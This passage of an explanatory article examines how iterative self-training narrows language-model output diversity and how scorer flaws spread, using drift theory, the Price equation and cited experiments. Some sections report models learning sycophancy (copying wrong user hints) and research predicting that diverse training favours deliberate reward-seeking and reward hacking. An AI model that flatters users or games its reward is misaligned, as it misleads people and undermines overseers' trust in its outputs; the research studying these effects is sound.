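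Other training loops stopped improving sooner. *ImProver 2* (2026) used repeated preference training to teach a model to rewrite mathematical proofs, for example to make them shorter. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, and later rounds levelled off or did worse. The paper attributes this to the model having already learned the most common and most productive rewrites, which left narrower and noisier examples to learn from. Selective breeding follows a similar pattern, in which common variants with large effects spread first.

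Gains can also slow when the questions become less varied. In R-Zero, a loop in which the models also write the training problems, the average mathematics score of a four-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. *R-Diverse* (2026) modified the loop to penalise problems that repeat earlier ones or exercise the same skills. With this change, the score rose through all five rounds and reached 52.6. Because the change was to the problems, their lack of variety probably caused much of the earlier decline.

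Slowing gains are therefore weak evidence for selection, since almost any kind of training slows as a model approaches the limit of what it can learn from its data. The shrinking gap between chosen and rejected answers is more specific evidence because it concerns the variation that selection would use up.

### Selection or more training

Each round both selects answers and changes the weights, so a fall in variety could come from either. One way to separate them is to change the amount of training on the same answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) varied the number of updates to a model before it samples a new batch. More updates led to lower entropy and less varied answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between entropy and n-gram diversity was 0.89. The scoring method stayed the same throughout, so the amount of training matters.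 But every extra update also pushes the model further towards the answers that scored well, so the loss of variety could come from this push or from a side effect of training in general.

*ReCo* (2026) changes how GRPO weights the sampled answers, to counteract the concentration of probability on a few of them. On a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, entropy ended at 0.164 with the new weights and 0.041 with ordinary GRPO. The KL divergence stayed on a similar scale, so the two models had moved about equally far by that measure. The distance a model moves in training therefore does not determine how much entropy it loses, and the weighting of answers makes a large difference.

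Repeated DPO does not always reduce variety. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) first gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a trait such as superstitious optimism. In each later round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Because the answers were paired this way instead of being ranked within one model's output, training favoured whatever distinguished the latest model from the original. With suitable settings the trait grew stronger each round, and in some runs it became extreme.

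Roe and colleagues measured variety by the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. To estimate it, they sampled five answers per prompt, averaged the negative log-probability per token and took the exponential of that average. In every optimism run where the trait grew, the branching factor rose too. In three runs with low β and many pairs, it later fell sharply as the answers became incoherent.

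The rejected answers may explain the rise. They are typical of the original model, so each round pushes probability away from the phrasings that model produces most often. If the original model's answers score lowest, Wang and colleagues' remedy also takes most of its rejected answers from that model, and it might preserve variety for the same reason. However, the branching factor measures variety in wording, and a model can express the same superstition in many ways.

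Roe and colleagues also restarted every round from the original model and trained it on the latest pairs. The trait then mostly stopped growing. This agrees with the theory of the KL penalty, in which changes compound only if each new model becomes the next reference. But restarting resets both the weights and the reference, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two lets the changes build up.

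## Loops without selection: how much diversity is lost anyway

Measuring the effect of selection requires an estimate of how much diversity the same training loop would lose without a scorer. Only the loss beyond that baseline is due to selection.

Suppose the developers of the bakery model skip the scoring and train it to imitate all four of its sampled answers. The model starts with an equal chance of giving each of the four names. Four samples include all four names only 9 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, at least one name repeats and another is missing, and the next model learns these accidental proportions. Sampling from that model then shifts the proportions again by chance.

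### Drift

This kind of random change is drift, and its average effect follows from a short argument. Let D be the chance that two answers drawn at random differ. The old model gives N answers, and the next model learns to reproduce them in exactly the proportions in which they occurred. Now draw two answers from that sample, allowing the same one to come up twice. With probability 1/N they are the same answer. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old model, and they differ with the old probability, D₀. Each round therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/N, and after T rounds

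$$
\mathbb{E}[D_T] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{T} D_0
$$

| Answers per round (N) | Diversity left after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 42% | 6% |
| 16 | 94% | 82% | 52% |
| 64 | 98% | 95% | 85% |

Population geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that it exactly describes a language model that stores only the frequency of each word, when each version is trained on text generated by the previous one. A word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. For example, a word with a frequency of one in 10,000 is missing from 37 per cent of batches of 10,000 words. If the model gives unseen words a probability of zero, a missing word never comes back, but a neural network never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in principle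 a lost word can return.

Keeping some old text slows drift. Riis's formula for the variance implies that if each generation's new batch stays the same size but replaces half the corpus instead of all of it, diversity shrinks a quarter as fast.

Drift has no preferred direction. If the four bakery names start with equal shares, every run eventually ends with a single name, but each name is the one left in a quarter of the runs. Each name's average share over many runs stays at 25 per cent throughout, so the averages don't show that every run collapsed to one name.

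### Why N is hard to define for a network

If developers train a model on 3,000 questions with one sampled answer each, N could be 1, because each question has only one answer, or 3,000, because one set of weights learns from all the answers. The formula leaves no diversity after one round if N is 1, but 97 per cent after a hundred rounds if N is 3,000.

The formula assumes perfect copying, but a training step only makes the sampled answer somewhat more probable. The alternatives remain possible, and the answers to other questions change too. Real animals don't reproduce as the Wright–Fisher model assumes either, so biologists use an effective population size, the N of an idealised population that would lose diversity at the observed rate. Researchers could calculate one for a network too, but only after measuring the loss they wanted to predict.

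### Repeated passes and truncated sampling

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, ran this kind of loop without a scorer. In each of five rounds, the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave one short answer to each of 3,000 factual questions and then trained on all of its answers. The average entropy per token of its answers fell by 60 per cent over four rounds.

This is surprising, because training a model on samples from its own distribution is neutral in expectation. The average push on the weights is

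$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0
$$

In the idealised case where each answer has its own logit, an answer with a probability of 0.9 gets an upward push of 0.1 the 90 per cent of the time that the model samples it. It gets a downward push of 0.9 the other 10 per cent of the time, so the pushes cancel out on average.

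Drift is also neutral only in expectation, so the argument doesn't guarantee that a particular run keeps its diversity. But it does imply that a steady fall in entropy isn't inherent to self-training. Sumit and colleagues traced the fall to two common design choices, training on every answer twice and sampling the answers from a truncated distribution.

| Training data in each round | Entropy kept per round | Entropy kept over four rounds | Runs |
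|---|---|---|---|
| All answers twice, truncated sampling | 79.5% | 40% | 3 |
| All answers twice, full sampling | 85.6% | 54% | 1 |
| Random half of the answers twice, truncated sampling | 88.1% | 60% | 3 |
| All answers once, truncated sampling | 94.4% | 79% | 3 |
| All answers once, full sampling | 100.3% | 101% | 1 |

Training on the same answers more than once had the larger effect. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards the sampled answers, so they no longer represent its current output distribution, and training on them again pushes it further in the same direction. Training twice on a random half of the answers takes as many steps as training once on all of them, but it left the model with less entropy, so the amount of training doesn't fully explain the effect.

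The truncation came from top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. With the threshold at 0.95, a token with a probability of at least 0.95 is always chosen. There was such a token at 73 per cent of steps before training and at 90 per cent after five rounds, so the samples exaggerated the model's sharpness more as that sharpness increased.

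In evolutionary terms, repetition strengthens drift, because the model copies a finite sample more closely. Truncation is more like selection, with an answer's probability as its fitness, so even a loop without a scorer can systematically favour some answers.

The number of answers is also a poor guide to N in these results. Two of the loops with truncation trained on one answer to each of the same 3,000 questions. If entropy followed the drift formula, N would be about 5 for the loop that repeated its answers and about 18 for the one that used each answer once. Sampling more answers per question also helped less than the formula predicts. With full sampling and repeated passes, the loss per round was 14 per cent with one answer per question, 10 per cent with two and 8 per cent with four, whereas under the formula it would halve with each doubling. However, entropy is not the same as D, and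 more answers also mean more training steps unless the developers reduce the number of passes.

These figures come from factual questions with answers of at most 32 tokens. Results might differ for prompts with many good answers, and the important case in which entropy stayed flat comes from a single run. Still, loops with selection can have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues, for example, also used truncated sampling.

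### Reused random numbers

Drift calculations assume that samples are independent. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that samples sometimes aren't independent because of how vLLM, a popular program for running language models, handles random seeds. A seed is the number from which a computer generates a sequence of pseudo-random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

At each step, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a developer sets one seed for a batch of prompts, every answer in the batch uses the same random numbers. If a token gets a very small number at the fifth step, vLLM will pick it at that step in many of the answers, whatever their prompts. Each answer is still a correct sample from the model, so checking individual answers doesn't reveal the problem.

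Liu and Han trained small models on their own continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs for three generations, using four rules for setting seeds. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were distinct at the end. That share started between 0.98 and 1 in every case.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for the whole batch, the same in every generation | 0.15 | 0.05 |
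| One seed for the whole batch, changed in every generation | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| A separate seed for each text, the same in every generation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A separate seed for each text, changed in every generation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fast loss happened only when the texts shared a seed and the next generation reused it. Training makes the sampled tokens more probable, so the same random numbers then produce them in even more texts. In both StableLM models, a single phrase ended up in at least 99 per cent of the texts. A reused seed therefore acts like a scorer with a fixed preference for arbitrary words. Training also builds this preference into the weights. When Liu and Han sampled from the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B with a separate seed for each text, 46 per cent of the texts still opened with the dominant phrase.

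The loop included some selection, because a quality filter kept 2,100 of the 4,200 texts in each generation. The filter applied under all four rules, so it can't explain the differences between them, though it might have contributed to the collapse under the reused seed. With separate seeds, the filter didn't noticeably reduce the variety of word sequences, but two Qwen models and Granite-3.3-2B became incoherent while their variety scores stayed high.

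Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the released data of a peer-reviewed study of collapse in a much larger model, Gemma-2-27B. Some of the fast collapses in the literature may therefore come from the sampling software. The problem would be less obvious in preference training, because vLLM gives each answer to a prompt a different seed if the answers belong to the same request. But the first answers to all the prompts would still share one set of random numbers, and the second answers would share another.

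### The learner's own biases

A learner that prefers some patterns to others changes what it passes on, even if it learns from a fair sample. Researchers in cultural evolution study this with iterated learning, in which each person learns a small artificial language from the previous person's output. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved that when every learner follows Bayes' rule, such a chain converges to the learners' prior, which is what they expected before seeing any data. In theory, the starting language then doesn't affect the end result.

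This suggests that we can tell drift from a shared bias by comparing separate runs, since drift leads them to different outcomes rather than all to the same one.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. They measured compositionality as the correlation between how much two sentences differ in meaning and how much they differ in grammatical form. Without a filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Training could have caused the rise by removing irregularities in the original text, so they also started from artificial text that had none. Compositionality still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

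Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to a preference for regular language, and the fall to the lack of pressure to communicate. Ordinary accounts of collapse predict only a decline, so the rise supports Guo and colleagues' explanation. But they trained on each passage three times, excluded unlikely tokens and sampled at temperature 0.8. The results of Sumit and colleagues suggest that those settings would sharpen a model whatever its linguistic biases, so the settings could explain part of the fall.

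They also compared using no filter with keeping 70 per cent of the passages, chosen either at random or because a larger model scored them highest on tests of whether a reader could recover their content. Compositionality lasted only when passages were chosen by score, so selection can preserve a property that an unfiltered loop loses.

Riis's theory distinguishes this kind of selection from selection that only favours what is already typical. If each generation publishes text according to its existing statistics, the corpus converges to a state in which a model that sees only a few words at a time can predict it as well as one that looks further ahead. If publication rewards a quality that requires longer-range structure, some of that structure survives.

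A filter can preserve the structure of generated text while reducing its diversity. Riis illustrated this with a model that predicts each word of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction from the previous two. Over ten generations without a filter, rare word combinations disappeared, so the model increasingly had to predict from less context, and its prose became more generic. Filtering out continuations that led to dead ends let the model use its full context for longer but made the text more repetitive.

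### When the measures disagree

Whether a loop without selection loses diversity can depend on how diversity is measured. Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own text at a range of sampling temperatures and found that each measure switched from falling to rising at a different temperature.

| Measure of word variety | Temperature above which it rose |
|---|---|
| Min-entropy, which depends only on the commonest word | 0.93 |
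| Collision entropy | 0.96 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.00 |
| Number of different words | 1.04 |

At a temperature of 0.98, diversity fell when measured by the number of distinct words but rose when measured by the dominance of the most common word. At 0.7, the temperature Yuan and colleagues used in the self-rewarding experiment, all four measures fell. GPT-2 is a much smaller and older model than theirs, so this is only a hint that their sampling alone could have reduced diversity.

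Drift doesn't explain the results at a temperature of 1. The D in the drift formula is 1 minus the chance that two draws match, and collision entropy is the negative logarithm of that chance. Drift lowers D, so it should make matches more common and reduce collision entropy. In GPT-2, collision entropy instead rose by 0.91 bits, which means that two randomly drawn words became almost half as likely to match. Something in the network's training outweighed drift, but Srivastava's experiments don't show what.

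The pattern is not necessarily a sign of damage, because training on human text could also reduce the number of different words and spread usage more evenly among them, even as the model got better at predicting text it hadn't seen. Guo and colleagues treat a fall in the Zipf exponent, which measures how steeply word frequency drops from common words to rare ones, as a sign of narrowing. But a lower exponent also means that common words dominate less, which would count as a gain in diversity on other measures.

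### Sixty runs with sixty outcomes

Either drift or selection could have made Zhong's sixty self-rewarding runs, published in October 2026, diverge. Zhong trained each copy of the model for 600 steps of GRPO on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself and moral dilemmas. The untrained model always called itself Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but the trained copies used names ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

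Pure drift is a poor explanation for such unusual identities. Under drift, an identity's chance of taking over equals its starting share, so one that the untrained model gave once in 10,000 answers would take over in about one run in 10,000. Either training favoured rare answers, or changes to the shared weights produced identities the model had almost never given before.

It fits better to suppose that selection amplified early chance differences. Before training, the model gave a single number in response to one of the two requests for a score in only 71 of 248 cases, and 42 of those numbers were nines. A group of sixteen answers would therefore have had only four or five clear scores on average, most of them the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so even small accidental differences within a group can produce full-sized updates. The model that gave the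 scores also changed with each step. If it came to rate a kind of answer more highly after producing more of it, an early accident would have reinforced itself.

The scores may also have stayed close to random, so that the runs moved apart without consistent selection. Replacing the model's own rewards with random ones would test this. If the personas still varied as much, self-rating would not be needed to explain the spread. Another test would be to copy a model partway through a run and continue each copy with a different random seed. If the copies ended up alike, that would show that early events had determined the outcome.

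Diversity collapse is a loss of variety within a run, which is hard to judge from the variety between runs. Under pure drift, every bakery model ends up giving only one name, but different models can settle on different names, so a collection of them still gives all four. Zhong found that the trained models were largely consistent across different questions. That consistency suggests many had settled on one persona, but it doesn't measure how much their answers to the same question varied.

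Different runs can also reach the same result. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes training that rewarded two models for not calling themselves language models, without specifying what they should be instead. In most runs, Mistral 7B became a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B produced a wider range of personas, mostly working-class people from rural America. The agreement between the Mistral runs points to a bias in the starting model or the reward, because drift would have led the runs to different personas.

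Zhong calls the sixty runs mostly a toy project. Many of the trained models tended to answer yes to any question, so their claims to be conscious or have feelings may reflect that tendency. Zhong therefore also compared the models without the ones that said yes excessively.

### The random-selection control

To isolate the effect of selection, a study needs a second loop that differs only in selecting at random. With DPO, developers can still pair the best answer with the worst, but toss a coin to decide which to mark as chosen. Pairing two random answers instead would also change the score gap, which is usually much smaller between random answers than between the best and the worst. With imitation, developers can keep the same number of answers at random. With GRPO, they can shuffle the rewards within each group, which leaves the mean and standard deviation unchanged.

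The loops with and without selection need the same prompts, sampling settings and number of passes, and after the first round each must sample from its own latest model. Because drift differs between runs, each loop also needs several runs. Researchers should measure variety within each run before averaging, because pooling the answers would count differences between runs as diversity. Wu and colleagues recorded falls in variety without such a baseline, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss came from selecting correct answers.

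Guo and colleagues used a random filter as a control of this kind, though for compositionality rather than for variety among answers to one prompt. Sumit and colleagues made a closer comparison. They trained one loop on the half of the answers in which the model was most confident and another on a random half, with the same number of training steps. The selective loop kept 83.0 per cent of its entropy per round and the random one kept 88.1 per cent. Over four rounds, those rates amount to losses of 53 and 40 per cent, so about three quarters of the selective loop's loss would have happened without selection.

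That fraction is rough, because Sumit and colleagues ran the selective loop only once. Selection by a reward model might also cause more or less loss than selection by confidence, which directly favours the lowest-entropy answers. Both loops used truncated sampling, which removes more as a model becomes sharper, so part of the extra loss in the selective loop may come from truncation that selection made worse. Sampling from the full distribution in both loops would remove this effect.

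## How flaws in the scorer spread through the model's answers

As selection narrows a model's answers, the remaining answers come to share features, some of them useless. The scorer may reward a useless feature directly, which makes that feature a quirk, or it may reward another feature that often accompanies the useless one.

There is an example of each in biology. In an experiment Andersson reported in 1982, researchers glued extra feathers to the tails of some male widowbirds. Those males mated more successfully, so the females were responding to the tails themselves. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues, who cite both cases, call a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the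 reward does not explicitly target it. The foxes' ears fit that definition better than the widowbirds' tails, which are closer to a quirk.

### The Price equation

Both cases follow an equation that George Price published in 1970. Let s measure how much of some trait an answer has, and let T be the average of s over the model's possible answers. Let ω be the factor by which a training step changes an answer's probability. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, so the average of ω under the old model is 1.

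To get an average under the new model, one can take the average under the old model and weight each answer by ω. If the step also changes the trait of a given answer from s to s + Δs, the change in T is

$$
\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega (s + \Delta s)] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}
$$

Because E[ω] is 1, E[ωs] − E[s] equals E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s. A trait becomes more common if the answers that have it gain probability, or if the same answers come to have more of it.

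If the trait is the word "Golden" in the bakery names, s is 1 for two of the four names and 0 for the others. One round of exponential weighting with β at 1 multiplies the four probabilities by 1.62, 1.32, 0.66 and 0.40. The covariance is 0.24, and the share of names containing "Golden" rises from 50 to 74 per cent. The calculation is the same whether those two answers scored well because of the word or because of something else about them.

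The transmission term is zero for a trait of the text, because a text that contains "Golden" still contains it after training. The term can be nonzero for a trait inside the network, because training can change how the model represents the same text. It can also be nonzero when the judge that measures the trait changes.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any training method and no experiment could refute it. Using it to make a prediction requires a rule for ω. Under exponential weighting with small differences in reward, ω is roughly 1 + (r − r̄)/β, and the selection term becomes Cov(r, s)/β. A trait then spreads in proportion to its covariance with the reward, whatever the reason for that covariance.

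### Traits that spread under an accurate reward

Soubki and colleagues began with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, all equally likely at the start. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. In some versions the trait was more common among good answers, and in others among bad ones.

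Over 2,000 steps of GRPO, a trait with no influence on the reward rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative. This is more informative than the match between the summed covariances and the trait's total change, which a mathematical identity guarantees. With at least 64 sampled answers per step, the estimated total change was within 0.0052 of the true change, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 0.024.

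They then studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control condition, each question came with a hint such as "My guess is B". The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time in different conditions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They ran each condition three times, with 100 updates per run. Each update used eight answers to each of 16 new questions.

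The sycophancy test had the model answer 512 fixed questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. The measure is how much more often the model picks a wrong option when the hint recommends it than when it doesn't. It is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

| Hints correct in training | Effect of a wrong hint after training |
|---|---|
| No hints | Near zero |
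| 10% | Near zero |
| 25% | Near zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model follows almost every wrong hint |

The Price estimate, averaged over the runs, ended within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

With four options, a hint right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, while one right half the time is twice as good. The models therefore learned to copy hints where copying worked better than guessing. A hint right only 10 per cent of the time is also useful, since a model that avoids the hinted option and guesses among the other three is right 30 per cent of the time. The near-zero result shows no sign that the models learned this, perhaps because the advantage over guessing is so small.

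Copying is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the trait in the exact calculation. The reward was not based on hints, but copying good hints led to correct answers in training, whereas the ears of Belyaev's foxes did not make them tame. The experiment still suggests that a better scorer may not be enough, because this scorer made no mistakes and half of the training conditions produced a model that abandons arithmetic for whatever the user suggests.

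In a further experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits inside a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features. They picked fifteen of the 32,768 features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base. In answers sampled before training, five were associated with correct solutions to school mathematics problems, five with wrong ones, and five with neither. They measured the features at one layer and trained only the layers after it, so training could not change the features of a given text and transmission was zero.

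Over 20 updates, features associated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept rising afterward. For the ten features that had been associated with right or wrong answers, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.98.

Training all the layers instead made transmission large for some features. Its average size was 55 per cent of the observed change among the five features that had been associated with correct answers, compared with 2 per cent among those associated with wrong ones. One feature weakened over the first three updates in every run even though selection favoured it. Selection raised it by about 0.10, but changes in how the network represented the same text lowered it by about 0.15. A developer who watched only the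 total change would have wrongly concluded that the reward disfavoured that feature.

The first estimates of those two effects were unreliable because a few heavily weighted answers dominated them, leaving samples of 512 answers only as informative as 6 to 12 independent ones. Soubki and colleagues measured both effects again on fresh, unweighted answers and found the same signs in all three runs.

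Soubki and colleagues' method requires the updated model, so it can explain what training did but not forecast what it will do. It also measures only traits that someone has thought to look for. They suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, but they did not test this.

*PRICE-RL*, a method for designing biological sequences, uses a similar split during training. It separates each update into a part that reweights sequences the model already produces and a part, called transmission, that moves the model towards new ones. The balance between the two serves as a warning sign for reward hacking, meaning high scores from exploiting flaws in the reward. Soubki and colleagues use "transmission" differently, and would still count a completely new kind of answer as selection if the old model gave it some tiny probability.

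### Habits that pay on every prompt

Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition is a related framework meant to replace qualitative arguments about training pressures with measurements. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including deliberately seeking reward.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical toy model. In the model, sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity is needed, and this relationship is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

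This is probably because a trick that works on only one of a hundred kinds of task earns reward in about 1 per cent of the training, while a habit that works on all of them earns it throughout. The same reasoning should apply to the scorer's quirks. The qualities that make a bakery name good don't help with a summary or a proof, but a scorer that favours long answers may do so on all three, so training pushes the shared weights in the same direction each time. General habits of style would then spread more easily than flaws specific to one topic. This is an inference from toy models, and neither source tests it on a flawed reward model.

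### A quirk under ranking

How fast a quirk spreads depends on what else the scorer has to go on. Suppose an answer's score is

$$
\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.3 \times \text{quirk} + \text{noise}
$$

where the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5. The variance of the score is then 1 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 1.34, and its standard deviation is 1.16.

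If the developers keep the best of five answers, the winner's score lies 1.163 standard deviations above the mean on average, which is the selection intensity. With normal distributions, the expected amount of a trait rises in a straight line with the score, and the Price equation reduces to

$$
\Delta T_{\text{best of five}} = 1.163 \times \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{score}, s)}{\text{SD}(\text{score})}, \qquad \Delta T_{\text{exponential}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{score}, s)}{\beta}
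$$

The table compares the two rules before and after the standard deviation of answer quality falls to 0.2. With β at 1, the rules start out almost equally strong.

| Rule | Variation in quality | Gain in quality per round | Gain in quirk per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Best of five | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

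Under best of five, the quirk spreads almost twice as fast once the answers no longer vary much in quality. One answer always wins, and when they are all about equally good, the quirk and the noise determine which. Under exponential weighting with a fixed β, the quirk gains 0.3/β in every round, however much quality varies. GRPO behaves more like best of five in this respect, because it also divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

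Ranking does not add more quirk per unit of quality than the other rule, though. Both add 0.3 units of quirk for each unit of quality in the early rounds and 7.5 in the late ones. The stopping point therefore matters more than the rule. A developer who runs a fixed number of rounds will end up with more of the quirk under ranking, but one who stops at a given quality will end up with about the same amount under either rule.

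The table holds the quirk's variance constant, which is roughly right at first. One tournament of five removes about 41 per cent of the variance in quality but only 4 per cent of the variance in the quirk, because the quirk has little influence on which answer wins. By the time quality has narrowed to 0.2, each tournament removes about 13 per cent of the quirk's variance, so the quirk would eventually spread more slowly too. Exponential weighting does not narrow a normal distribution, so under that rule something else would have to reduce the variation in quality, such as an upper limit on quality or drift.

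Outliers can reverse the comparison between exponential weighting and ranking. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains an odd string that earns ten extra points from the scorer. With β at 1, exponential weighting multiplies the odds of these answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises their share from 0.1 to 96 per cent in one round. Keeping the best of five can at most multiply their share by five, so they reach 0.5 per cent after one round and need five rounds to reach 96 per cent. Ranking therefore protects against rare, large errors but amplifies common, small ones, much as it does in a genetic algorithm.

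### When the scorer stays fixed

The quirk in the example is harmless. If it made answers worse, the same arithmetic would make people's valuation of the answers rise and then fall. Suppose people value an answer at its quality minus half its quirk, while the scorer still adds 0.3 times the quirk. The covariance between the score and what people value is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 at first, and 0.04 − 0.15 = −0.11 after quality has narrowed. Under best of five, people's valuation rises by 0.85 in an early round and falls by 0.21 in a late one. The scorer is the same in both rounds, but selection has removed most of the variation in quality, which raises both the score and people's valuation.

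This pattern is called overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it as the usual result of training against a fixed reward model. The language model's reward score almost always keeps rising, while its quality by human standards rises for a time and then often declines. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem but don't remove it.

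Researchers have studied scorers' bias towards long answers more than any other flaw, and the answers of the first self-rewarding model more than doubled in length over two rounds. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) isolates the labeller's effect by labelling the same answers in two ways, once with GPT-4o as the judge and once by a rule of thumb based on the size of the model that wrote each answer. After DPO, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average than the model trained on the rule's labels. The likely cause, according to the paper, is the judge's known preference for long answers. The comparison covered one round, so it shows the initial increase but not whether the growth compounds.

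DPO may add a length bias of its own. The trained model implies a reward for every answer, β times log ρ(y), which is a sum over the answer's tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Park and colleagues that this implied reward is only weakly correlated with length on the training pairs but substantially correlated with it on the trained model's own answers. In a loop of several rounds, the next round uses these answers.

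Correcting for length has proved difficult. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) ran DPO repeatedly, using each new model as the next reference, and tested two common remedies as baselines. The first subtracts a length penalty from the reward model's score before labelling. It often failed, and the setting that shortened answers most in the first round also made them worse. The second, R-DPO, changes the training loss. Through four rounds it reduced the average length from 1,709 to 1,613, about 6 per cent.

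*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias redirects selection pressure to others. Under ranking, some of this redirection follows from the arithmetic. If the spread in quality has narrowed to 0.2 and the scorer has two independent quirks with a weight of 0.3 each, a tournament of five raises both by 0.51 per round. If the developers remove one quirk from the score, the other rises by 0.57, because it now accounts for more of the difference between winners and losers. Exponential weighting with a fixed β does not have this effect, so a test that corrected one bias under both rules would show how much of the redirection comes from ranking.

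### When developers retrain the scorer

Retraining the scorer can change the 0.3 weight it gives the quirk. With β at 1, a fixed scorer adds 3.0 units of quirk over ten rounds of exponential weighting. If new labels halve the weight after every round, the total is 0.6. Reducing the weight to zero would not remove the quirk that has already spread, because nothing would select against it. To remove it, the scorer has to penalize the quirk, and the model has to produce some answers without it.

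Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They could not ask people for every label, so they used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained much smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on its labels and used them for scoring. This let them compare the flawed score with the "gold" score it was meant to approximate, which came from the larger model.

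In each round, the latest 410-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. A new small reward model learned from the labels, and the language model then trained against it for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Most results are averages over eight runs.

In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and became negative once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds of relabelling, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round restarted from the original model. The gap between the gold score and the scorer's own score narrowed in every round, but the gains levelled off after about the third, and some overoptimisation remained.

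Keeping all the labels from earlier rounds worked best, possibly just because the reward model had four times as many labels by the fourth round. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 labels also did much better than the first one, which was trained on the same number. Their labels were for answers from a model that had already been trained against a reward model, which must have helped them catch its mistakes.

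The results without the restart are more relevant to a loop in which each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues carried the language model forward, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to lost entropy. In terms of the Price equation, a better scorer can act only on differences between answers, and if hardly any are left, the covariance is close to zero however the scorer ranks the answers. Diversity collapse therefore prevents developers from correcting the effects of flaws in the scorer.

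Starting each round partway between the previous model's starting point and its end point led to steady improvement on average, especially with the larger reward model, but it did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

The models were very small, and the KL penalty was extremely weak (β = 0.0001). A divergence of 200 is far beyond the 12.9 that ten rounds of keeping the best of four would produce, so the collapse is weak evidence about loops with milder selection and only a few rounds. The gold judge was also a reward model, so the experiment would have missed any bias it shared with the small models trained to imitate it. The retraining also used new gold labels in every round. In a closed loop, the labels come from a model, so retraining the scorer would not correct it against an outside standard.

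### When the model scores itself

If the trained model is also the judge, the weight its scores give to a quirk can grow. Suppose writing more of the quirk raises that weight by a fifth each round. Ten rounds with β at 1 then add 7.8 units, compared with 3.0 for a fixed scorer. The growth rate is invented, and the weight could also shrink if the model became a better judge.

Language models often favour their own answers when they act as judges, a tendency called self-preference bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies this bias on open-ended tasks across models of different sizes and versions, and tries to reduce it by adjusting the style of the answers and the post-training data. It doesn't track the bias through rounds of self-training.

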